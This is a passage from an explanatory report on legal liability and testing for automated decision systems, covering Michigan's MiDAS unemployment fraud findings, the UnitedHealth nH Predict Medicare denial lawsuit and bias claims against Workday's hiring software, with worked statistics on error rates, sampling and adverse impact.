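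Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead claimant, found a debt of $34,475 on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. Michelle Davison learned of hers about 18 months after the fraud finding, when the agency took her tax refund.

The evidence on delivery is less one-sided than these stories. In his March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan noted that somebody had checked Cahoo's online account 22 times between the first questionnaire and the fraud findings a year later. Cahoo testified that she had probably seen the documents but did not know whether she had read them. Careful reading would not have helped much, because the questionnaire did not give the grounds for suspicion and the fraud notice stated only that the claimant's actions indicated an intention to mislead.

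### How often the findings were wrong

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that staff had warned her the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the Department of Labor reported that the agency's practices broke federal law.

The best-known error rate, 93 per cent, comes from the agency's first review of fully automated findings. The agency re-examined 22,427 findings and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Judges and lawyers have sometimes credited this figure to the state's Auditor General, but the claimants' lawyers conceded in 2019 that they had taken it from news articles and that the state had never produced such an audit report.

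By August 2017 the agency had reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from the period, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). It reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. If the first 22,427 cases were all among these, it reversed about 74 per cent of the rest.

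The same review covered 22,589 cases that MiDAS had started and then passed to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44 per cent of them. Adding a person therefore did not eliminate errors. Nor does the figure show that human involvement halved the error rate, because the cases that reached investigators may have been different from the start. About halfway through these cases, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72 per cent of the reversals involved averaged wages. An investigator who trusted the $100 a week in Doe's file would have reached the same wrong answer as the software.

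A reversal did not always mean the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not due but had not meant to cheat, so MiDAS had often flagged a real overpayment but wrongly labeled it fraud. That error was still serious, because the fraud finding turned a $400 debt into one of more than $3,000. In other cases, the agency reversed the finding because the employer would not supply weekly wage figures, so nobody established what had happened.

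### Three tests before launch

The agency could have found the fault with a small test on old cases. It had years of files from before MiDAS, and employers could have supplied week-by-week pay records for a sample of them. Testers would then have run the sample through the software and compared its findings with those records. An error this common shows up after checking only a few findings. If 85 per cent of findings are wrong, the chance that three picked at random are all correct is 0.15³, or about 1 in 300. The sample would have had to include claimants who did not reply, because their cases produced most of the findings.

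Testers could have found some of the faults without any data. Anyone who worked through Doe's case by hand would have seen that spreading wages evenly made no sense.

A limit on penalties would have reduced the harm from any errors the replay missed. The agency could have stopped after 1,000 automatic findings, collected nothing on them, and waited for judges to decide the first appeals. MiDAS made at least 40,195 automatic findings in about 22 months, so on average it would have reached the limit in under three weeks. Appeals settled 4,955 of the period's fraud cases, about 7 per cent, which suggests some 70 appeals from the first 1,000 findings. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency decisions of all kinds that they reviewed. At that rate, they would have reversed or modified about 30 of the 1,000 findings.

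Appeals provide limited feedback on a system's accuracy because they leave out people who don't appeal, as disputes over Medicare coverage also show. A manager who saw 30 reversals in 1,000 might have wrongly concluded that the system was 97 per cent accurate. The agency would have needed to investigate a random sample of the people who didn't appeal as well.

For the third test, the agency could have sent a few hundred questionnaires, counted the replies and telephoned the people who had not answered to find out whether the letters had arrived. Failure to reply is evidence of fraud only if an innocent person would have replied, and a letter sent to an old address goes unanswered whether or not the person committed fraud.

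People involved in the project raised some of these problems. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that his advice "went unheeded". CSG Government Solutions, the contractor that managed the project, recommended a questionnaire that made clear it was about fraud, but the agency did not adopt it. The agency did follow CSG's advice to spread wages evenly when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures.

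### Bauserman: when the clock starts

Grant Bauserman had collected benefits lawfully until March 2014. That December the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested in time, but in June 2015 the agency took his tax refund before reviewing the evidence he had sent. He sued the state on 9 September. The agency admitted its mistake on 30 September and later returned the money.

Anyone suing the state in Michigan's Court of Claims had six months to file the claim or give notice of it. Bauserman's deadline was early June 2015 if the period began with the accusation in December 2014, or December 2015 if it began when the agency seized his refund. The earlier deadline passed before the agency had taken any money from him. In 2017 an appeals court applied that deadline and dismissed the case. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court reversed that decision for Bauserman and another claimant,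 Teddy Broe, holding that the period starts when the state first deprives a person of property. A third claimant, Karl Williams, had missed even the later deadline and lost his claim.

The state then argued that it could not owe damages for breaching its own constitution. The agency had already repaid both men, so they were seeking compensation beyond a refund. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that they could sue for it. The ruling lets people claim damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has already provided an adequate remedy. The court found the ordinary benefits appeal inadequate because it could correct a benefits decision but not compensate anyone for losing property without a fair process.

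The court also made the state vicariously liable for its agents, whether or not they were following official policy. A claimant therefore doesn't have to identify which of the people who designed, approved and ran a system was personally to blame. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that only the legislature may create a right to damages. Federal law has moved toward his view. The US Supreme Court has almost entirely ended suits for damages brought directly under the federal constitution, as the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) explains, so victims of a similar system elsewhere may have no equivalent claim.

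Michigan agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan (2024) that all of them would recover more than they had lost.

As many as 40,000 people might have had claims, by one estimate at the time of the 2022 ruling. The settlement left most of them out because it covered only people whose money the agency first took on or after a cut-off date, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. The cut-off probably came from the six-month limit, which reached back only to March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued. Someone who lost a tax refund in 2014 under the same faulty rule got nothing from the settlement.

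### Cahoo: vendors and officials

In March 2017, Cahoo and others sued three contractors and nineteen agency employees in federal court. They sued under section 1983, a law that allows claims against people and companies that violate constitutional rights while exercising state power. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit appeals court let one claim go ahead, for taking property without a fair process. The judges wrote that "MiDAS did not create itself" and rejected the officials' argument that the software had caused the harm.

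In 2020 Lawson refused to let the claimants sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused. Whether the agency had treated a person fairly depended partly on whether that person had received its letters, and the court would have to examine that case by case because the agency had a poor record of delivering them.

Two contractors, CSG and FAST Enterprises, which built the system, argued that the agency had made the decisions. Lawson ruled in 2021 that a jury could still hold them liable, because the agency's unfair findings were a foreseeable result of their work. CSG had helped write a specification for software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". FAST had a better argument, since it may have had little control over policy, but it had agreed to help make the system comply with the law. Lawson also rejected FAST's defence that it was only doing what the state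 asked. The claims against both companies were still pending in June 2023.

The claimants had less success against the officials because Section 1983 does not make supervisors vicariously liable for their staff. Each claimant had to show what each official had personally done. Lawson dismissed the claims against three of the five remaining officials for lack of such evidence. He kept Moffett-Massey and Geskey in the case because of their part in approving the questionnaires and notices.

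In 2023 the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 for those two as well. It applied qualified immunity, which protects officials unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. Earlier cases forbade states to cut off benefits without a hearing. But the four remaining claimants had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them, and the agency took their money only months or years later, after they could have appealed. The majority found no precedent against that. Batchelder, dissenting, argued that the harm occurred when the system found them guilty, and that a right to appeal means little to someone who doesn't know about the finding. The majority agreed with her that the system was hard to defend as policy, but said the result would have been the same if people had done all the work instead of software.

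### Late discovery and the case for finality

The federal court measured time differently from the Michigan Supreme Court, allowing three years from when the claimant knew or should have known of the injury. Kristen Mendyk needed that rule because the agency made its findings against her in late 2013 and January 2014, more than three years before she sued. The agency had mailed the letters to a house where her ex-husband lived, and Lawson left the question of when she found out for trial.

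Starting the time limit for suing at the seizure worked for Bauserman because people tend to notice a missing tax refund. It would not help the baker whose loan application an AI agent wrongly refused, because nothing is seized. If the limit ran from the refusal, the baker could lose the right to sue before learning that the agent had misread a bank statement. Victims of errors like these have a real chance to sue only if the limit starts when they discover the error.

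The case for strict deadlines is still serious. A public agency has to know at some point what it owes, and today's taxpayers pay for old mistakes. Evidence also becomes less reliable over time. When lawyers questioned Geskey, he gave two different accounts of when he had taken charge of the policy group. The date mattered because it bore on whether he had approved the forms before launch. Some claimants also choose to wait. Suzette Heathcote's lawyer knew about her claim before Cahoo sued, but let others litigate for almost four years before asking to join, and the court refused. A discovery rule also leads to arguments over what each person knew and when, as Mendyk's case shows.

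At the time, Michigan law gave the agency six years to accuse a claimant of fraud, but gave the claimant only 30 days to appeal and six months to sue. If wage records were reliable enough to support an accusation after six years, they were also reliable enough to test it. A fairer rule would start the claimant's deadlines when the claimant discovers the accusation and add an outer limit of some years, as European product liability law does. An agency that wanted cases settled sooner could start those deadlines immediately by confirming that its letters arrive and explain the accusation.

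## Medicare coverage denials: when only appeals reveal errors

We know how often MiDAS was wrong because Michigan eventually re-examined the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. There has been no such review in a similar dispute over Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, over nH Predict, a tool that forecasts how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. They say it has a 90 per cent error rate, but that figure comes from appeals, which reveal very little about the denials nobody appealed.

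### A forecast of when a patient should go home

After a stroke or a broken hip, many patients spend weeks in a nursing facility before they can manage at home. Private insurers run Medicare Advantage plans under contract with Medicare, and they decide how long to pay for their members' "post-acute" care of this kind. They often decide during the stay, so a patient who loses coverage has to leave or start paying.

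The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) describes nH Predict as a tool that compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients, then estimates a length of stay and a discharge date. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used this estimate to decide when to stop paying. Its staff allegedly had to keep nursing stays within 1 per cent of the projected days or risk dismissal. For one patient with a 20-day projection, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average, an employee who gave one patient two extra days would have had to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

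UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for naviHealth, the subsidiary that built the tool, told BenefitsPRO (2023) that the tool was a guide to the help a patient might need and was not designed to make coverage determinations. The company said in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025) that medical directors make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) rejects the plaintiffs' whole account of how the tool works and how staff used it, and no court has decided which side is right.

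nH Predict only produces a forecast, so it is not an AI agent. If the plaintiffs are right, the staff targets gave that forecast decision authority in all but name. If the company is right, the forecast was advice.

As SR 11-7 recognised for bank models, each use of a model needs its own test. Suppose half of all patients with a certain fracture need more than 20 days of care and half need fewer. Twenty days is then the best single forecast, and a nurse planning discharges would find it useful. But if an insurer used it as a cut-off, half the patients would lose coverage while they still needed care. Past stays are also flawed training data, because their length depends partly on when an insurer stopped paying.

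The treating doctor's view is not a perfect standard either. A facility that charges by the day earns more from a longer stay, so an insurer has a legitimate reason to question some recommendations.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. UnitedHealth admits that it did not cover the later care but disputes the plaintiffs' account of the decision.

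### Ninety per cent of the appeals

The plaintiffs allege that more than 90 per cent of appealed denials are reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right and UnitedHealth issues 100,000 denials, patients would appeal about 200 and win more than 180, while nobody would re-examine the other 99,800.

The appeal data are consistent with any error rate from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. The insurer made 180 errors if all 99,800 unappealed denials were correct, and 99,980 if they were all wrong.

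Patients choose whether to appeal, so the unappealed denials may not resemble the appealed ones. Patients with strong cases and determined relatives are more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among the other denials. But the frailest patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to pursue them, which would make it lower. Appeals alone could have made MiDAS look accurate, and the plaintiffs' lawyers use the same kind of evidence to conclude that nH Predict is wrong 90 per cent of the time.

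Not every reversal corrects an error, either. Sometimes a doctor sends a record that was missing the first time. The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays any claim that reaches the late stages of appeal, to keep it out of court. If that is true, some denials were reversed without anyone finding them wrong. The allegation supports the plaintiffs' argument that the appeals process is futile, but it makes their error rate less reliable.

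Both figures are also poorly sourced. The plaintiffs plead the 90 per cent "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims their clients believe but cannot yet prove. UnitedHealth Group denies the figure and says it seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market rather than the company's own plans. The 0.2 per cent comes from a study of a different product, the insurance sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, mostly to people under 65.

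Potter gives better figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole. In 2023 its insurers refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, which is approval before treatment. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the refusals, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. That makes roughly 384,000 appeals and at least 307,000 reversals. If every reversal corrected an error, at least 9.6 per cent of the refusals were wrong. The share could still be as high as about 98 per cent, because nobody appealed the other 2.8 million refusals and any of them could have been wrong.

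### Re-reviewing denials that nobody appealed

An insurer could narrow that range by having independent clinicians review a random sample of unappealed denials. Random selection does not depend on who had the energy to complain.

The sample can be surprisingly small. If a share *p* of the unappealed denials is wrong, a random sample of *n* will usually give an estimate within

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

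of the true share, where "usually" means 95 times in 100. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so a cautious tester assumes that value. For a margin of five percentage points,

*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384.2,

which rounds up to 385. The number would be almost the same for 10 million denials, because the margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the pile. At an hour a case, one clinician could finish in about ten weeks.

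Suppose the clinicians find that 96 of the 385 denials, or 25 per cent, were wrong. The true share is then probably between 21 and 29 per cent, which would mean about 20,600 to 29,200 errors among the 99,800 unappealed denials, compared with the 180 that appeals revealed.

The inspector general of the US health department published a review of this kind in 2022. It took a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 per cent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That share is far below the success rate of appeals, which suggests that reversal rates are a poor guide to how often denials in general are wrong. The review predates most of the disputed use of nH Predict and covered many kinds of care, so it doesn't show how often UnitedHealth wrongly ended nursing stays.

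The reviewers should not see the original decision or the tool's forecast, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. Two clinicians should judge some of the same cases separately, because if they often disagree, part of the measured error rate is difference of opinion. Testing for bias requires a larger sample. To compare patients who live alone with those who live with family, the insurer would need about 385 cases from each group, and the margin of error on the difference would still be about seven points.

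Re-review is best done quickly, because a clinician who finds a mistake within two days can restore coverage while the patient is still in the facility. But even a perfect re-review can establish only whether the denial followed the coverage rules, because nobody can observe how a patient who went home would have fared with another two weeks of care (the selective labels problem).

### A lawsuit about who decided

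Medicare patients normally have to take a denial through four levels of appeal before they can sue. None of the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth had completed all four, but in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let them sue anyway (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). They allege that UnitedHealth issues a new denial whenever a patient wins an appeal, and pays the few claims that get near the end of the process. At this stage of the case, the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and if they are, almost nobody could complete the process.

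Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims, including insurance bad faith, unfair insurance practices and a form of negligence. He found them barred by pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting or competing state law, because the Medicare Act replaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans with federal standards.

The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in the contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that its clinical staff and physicians "make decisions on the health care services you receive". Tunheim reasoned that a court could apply "basic contract principles" (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025) to check whether the company had followed its own documents.

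This makes accuracy almost irrelevant. An insurer that promised human decisions could lose if it used a flawless machine but win if its doctors personally made terrible decisions. It could also avoid future legal claims by rewording the promise.

The plaintiffs' main theory of damages would not require them to prove which of thousands of denials were wrong. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their insurance because the price included human review they did not get. But many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond Medicare's standard one, and UnitedHealth also invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop customers from challenging a price that a regulator has on file. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) records that Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins allowed the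 company to add that defence on 1 September. She did not rule on whether it succeeds.

The most useful product of the case so far may be the evidence. In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company also has to produce:

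- projected savings on post-acute care from its purchase of naviHealth
- records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of staff who recommend post-acute care
- its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool.

The board's papers could show whether anyone validated nH Predict before staff relied on it, and the staff records could help show whether the alleged 1 per cent target existed. Elkins did not require the company to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, so the plaintiffs cannot run the tool on old cases and measure its errors themselves.

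Elkins also cited a US Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase could reflect wrongful denials, but it could also mean that UnitedHealth began refusing stays it should have refused earlier.

UnitedHealth asked for more time to collect records going back nearly nine years, and Elkins moved the March deadline to 29 April, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. She then granted another short extension. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members and required the case to be ready for trial around December 2027. Those dates may have slipped, since in September she postponed an expert deadline and invited both sides to propose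 other new deadlines. By mid-October, Georgetown Law's docket list showed no settlement, no certified class and no ruling on whether UnitedHealth had broken its promise. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit, Potter notes.

### Paying reviewers from the savings

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required approval in advance. In 2023 it handled fewer than 400,000 prior authorisation requests, while the private plans handled nearly 50 million, according to Potter. In January 2026 the government began testing wider use of prior authorisation in six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under the pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), it hires technology companies to review requests using AI. The pilot covers a few treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or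 fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. A doctor can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

Software can help approve a request, but a licensed clinician has to make any decision to refuse one. This rule doesn't ensure that the clinician reviews the request carefully. According to a lawsuit that Potter describes, Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches at about one a second. Those denials would satisfy a rule that only required a clinician to make the decision. A stricter rule would also set a minimum review time, or require the clinician to write down the reason before seeing the software's recommendation.

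Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures of quality. Suppose a treatment costs $10,000 and the company gets 10 per cent of any saving. It earns $1,000 for correctly refusing an unnecessary treatment. If it wrongly approves one, it misses out on that $1,000, so it has a good reason to look for wrongful approvals and improve its software until they are rare.

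The company also earns $1,000 when it wrongly refuses a necessary treatment and nobody contests the refusal. If the doctor resubmits the request and wins, the saving disappears. The company therefore learns of wrongful refusals only when someone contests them. Even if nobody intends it, engineers who focus on errors that cost the company money will fix those and leave the uncontested refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers have a similar incentive, because they receive a largely fixed payment for each member and keep what they do not spend. However, a patient sent home too early may return to hospital at the insurer's expense, which gives insurers some reason to avoid wrongful refusals.

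Quality adjustments can correct the incentive only if they take into account refusals that nobody contests. Medicare could have independent clinicians re-review a random 1 in 20 of these refusals and fine the company for each one found wrongful. In the example, the fine would have to be more than $20,000 to outweigh the company's gains, because the sample would miss about 19 errors for every one it caught.

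## Workday and automated hiring: bias assessment and the vendor's liability

A rejected job applicant may never learn that software scored the application or who made that software, whereas a patient who loses Medicare coverage knows which company refused to pay. Workday, a California company, sells some of the most widely used hiring software. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through it in 2024 and made about 27 million job offers. Rejected applicants are suing Workday, alleging that its AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. No court has decided whether they do, and the evidence that would settle the question is hard to get.

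### Setting up a bias assessment

Suppose a hotel chain wants an AI agent to read applications for receptionist jobs, invite some people to interview and reject the rest. Before launch, the chain has to choose which groups to compare. Discrimination law gives a minimum list, but the chain should also check combinations, because an agent can treat women and Black applicants fairly on average and still reject too many Black women. Some groups are hard to measure because employers seldom record disability and many applicants leave out their age.

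The chain then chooses which outcome to compare. Invitations to interview are the best choice here, because the agent decides who gets them. If the chain compared job offers instead, its human interviewers might cancel out the agent's bias or add their own.

Next, testers run a large batch of old applications through the agent without letting it contact anyone, and count how many people it would have invited from each group. If they find a difference, they ask whether chance could explain it, whether it is big enough to matter, and what causes it. Perhaps the agent marks people down for gaps in employment, which affects more women than men. The testers can remove that penalty and run the batch again. If employment gaps don't predict how well receptionists work, ignoring them won't make the chain's hires any worse.

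A gap may remain because the job really requires a skill that is less common in one group, such as fluent German. US law allows an employer to justify such a requirement, though a claimant can reply that a less discriminatory method would work as well. If the chain can neither justify nor remove the gap, it should not let the agent reject people, but the agent could still send invitations and pass everyone else to a recruiter. The chain should write down the largest gap it will tolerate before it sees the results, because a manager with a launch deadline could otherwise justify almost any gap.

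### The four-fifths guideline

A group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions.

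Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply to the hotel chain, and the agent selects 100 men and 72 women. The selection rates are 25 and 18 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72, which is below the guideline.

To see whether chance could explain the gap, testers divide it by the typical size of a chance gap:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p* is the rate for everyone together, here 172 out of 800, or 21.5 per cent. The result is 0.07 ÷ 0.029, or about 2.4. If the agent treated men and women alike, a gap this large would turn up less than 2 per cent of the time. The usual threshold is a *z* of 1.96, which corresponds to 5 per cent.

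Now suppose the chain runs a small pilot with 40 men and 40 women, and the agent selects 10 men and 7 women. The impact ratio is 0.70, slightly worse than before, but *z* is only about 0.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 40 per cent of the time.

A pilot of 80 people is close to useless for detecting bias, so a manager's report that it "found no significant bias" is very weak evidence that the agent is unbiased. If the agent's true selection rates were 25 and 18 per cent, the pilot would produce a statistically significant gap only about one time in eight. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap, the chain would need about 540 applicants in each group. The four-fifths guideline is also unreliable in a pilot this small. Even if the agent selected exactly 25 per cent of each group in the long run, one group's selection rate would fall below four-fifths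 of the other's in about 55 per cent of such pilots. With 400 people in each group, that figure drops to about 7 per cent.

Very large samples create the opposite problem. With 40,000 men and 40,000 women, selection rates of 25 and 24 per cent give a *z* of about 3.3 but an impact ratio of 0.96. The gap is almost certainly real but small, so testers need both the *z* and the impact ratio.

### Equal selection or equal errors

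An agent that selects two groups at equal rates can still make more mistakes about one of them. Unequal rates can also occur without any mistakes. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, of whom 50 in group A and 30 in group B would make good receptionists. A perfect agent would invite exactly those 80 people, yet group B's impact ratio would be 0.60.

The chain could instead require the agent to invite 40 people from each group. Even the best possible agent would then have to reject 10 good applicants from group A and invite 10 unsuitable ones from group B. It would wrongly reject 20 per cent of the good applicants in group A and none in group B. An accurate agent cannot equalise both measures unless the two groups contain the same share of good applicants.

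Which measure should come first depends partly on where the 50 and the 30 came from. If they reflect managers' ratings of past receptionists, and the managers were biased, an agent that agrees with the ratings only looks accurate. Selection rates don't depend on anyone's opinion of who is good at the job, which is a strong practical reason to start with them.

They are also much easier to obtain, because the chain can't observe how well rejected applicants would have worked, a problem known as selective labels. The chain can partly fill that gap by interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants, with interviewers who don't know what the agent decided. An unsuccessful interview wastes an hour, so this costs far less than a bank's trial loans, which lose thousands of dollars per default. However, an interview is an imperfect guide to how well someone would work.

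### Identical résumés with different names

Researchers can avoid the problem of the missing outcomes by giving a model the same résumé under two different names. The qualifications are identical, so they cannot explain any difference in treatment.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied this method to commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and to several open models. Earlier work had suggested that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates then appeared, even with the anti-bias instructions. The gaps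 favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

Removing the names did not solve the problem, because models could infer race from details such as the college a candidate had attended. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the problem. Neutralising the patterns in a model's internal activity that corresponded to race and gender usually cut the gap to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. But a hotel chain that rents a commercial model cannot alter the model's internal activity, so only the provider could apply this fix.

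A 12-point gap in selection rates between two groups lowers the impact ratio more when an employer selects fewer applicants. Rates of 92 and 80 per cent give a ratio of 0.87, while rates of 32 and 20 per cent give 0.63.

Other experiments found bias in different directions. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, but gave Black men lower scores. At a typical cut-off, these differences changed the chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank documents by how closely they match a job description. Across more than 500 résumés and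 500 job descriptions in nine occupations, the models favoured white-associated names in 85 per cent of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11 per cent. These percentages measure how often a significant preference appeared, not how large it was.

Hiring models can also be biased on grounds that no discrimination law mentions. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that models favoured résumés they had generated themselves. In simulations across 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who wrote their own résumés.

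Employers can now buy much newer models, so none of these figures measures current products. The results also differ on whether AI favours men or women, so the hotel chain cannot look up the answer and has to test its own agent with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off. It needs both kinds of test, because swapping names would not reveal a penalty for employment gaps when both copies of the résumé have the same gap.

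### New York's audit law

New York City has required bias audits since July 2023, when it began enforcing Local Law 144. The law covers employers that use automated tools to replace or substantially assist human judgment in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. If the tool produces scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

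The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, though anyone who sued under another law could use that figure as evidence. The audit also does not have to cover age or disability, two of the four kinds of discrimination alleged against Workday.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under it. An employer that thinks its recruiters give enough weight to other evidence can conclude that it doesn't need an audit, and outsiders cannot check whether that is true.

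The city relied heavily on complaints to enforce the law, which is a poor way to find violations that applicants cannot see. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* that the responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected 75 per cent of them. The auditors also found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies in which the department had found only one.

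The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but even with better enforcement, the law would still set no pass mark for audits. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports a maximum penalty of $1,500 per violation for each day. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could therefore owe about half a million dollars if the violation were detected.

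### Mobley sues the vendor

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection allegedly arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the contract work he was already doing there.

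In June 2021, Mobley complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination. The EEOC dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025). He sued only Workday. He would have had only a single rejection as evidence against any one employer.

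His surviving claims rest on disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. A claimant must identify the practice and show that it caused a significant disparity, but doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. The claim therefore resembles strict liability, except that the defendant can try to justify the practice.

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers, and they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. Workday argued that it only sells software. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers have delegated a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. Like the UnitedHealth ruling, this one took the allegations as true, so it established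 that Mobley could sue Workday but did not decide whether Workday's tools had done what he alleged.

Lin used the example of a spreadsheet to explain the limits of the rule. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the employer made the choice and the program carried it out. An email provider that delivers the rejections isn't an agent either. Workday's tools allegedly did more by helping to choose which applicants to recommend and which to reject.

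She also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who use the tool without knowing this have not intentionally discriminated, so if the vendor were exempt, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination.

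Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday discriminated on purpose, because he had not alleged facts showing intent. She also rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, since it did not find workers for employers.

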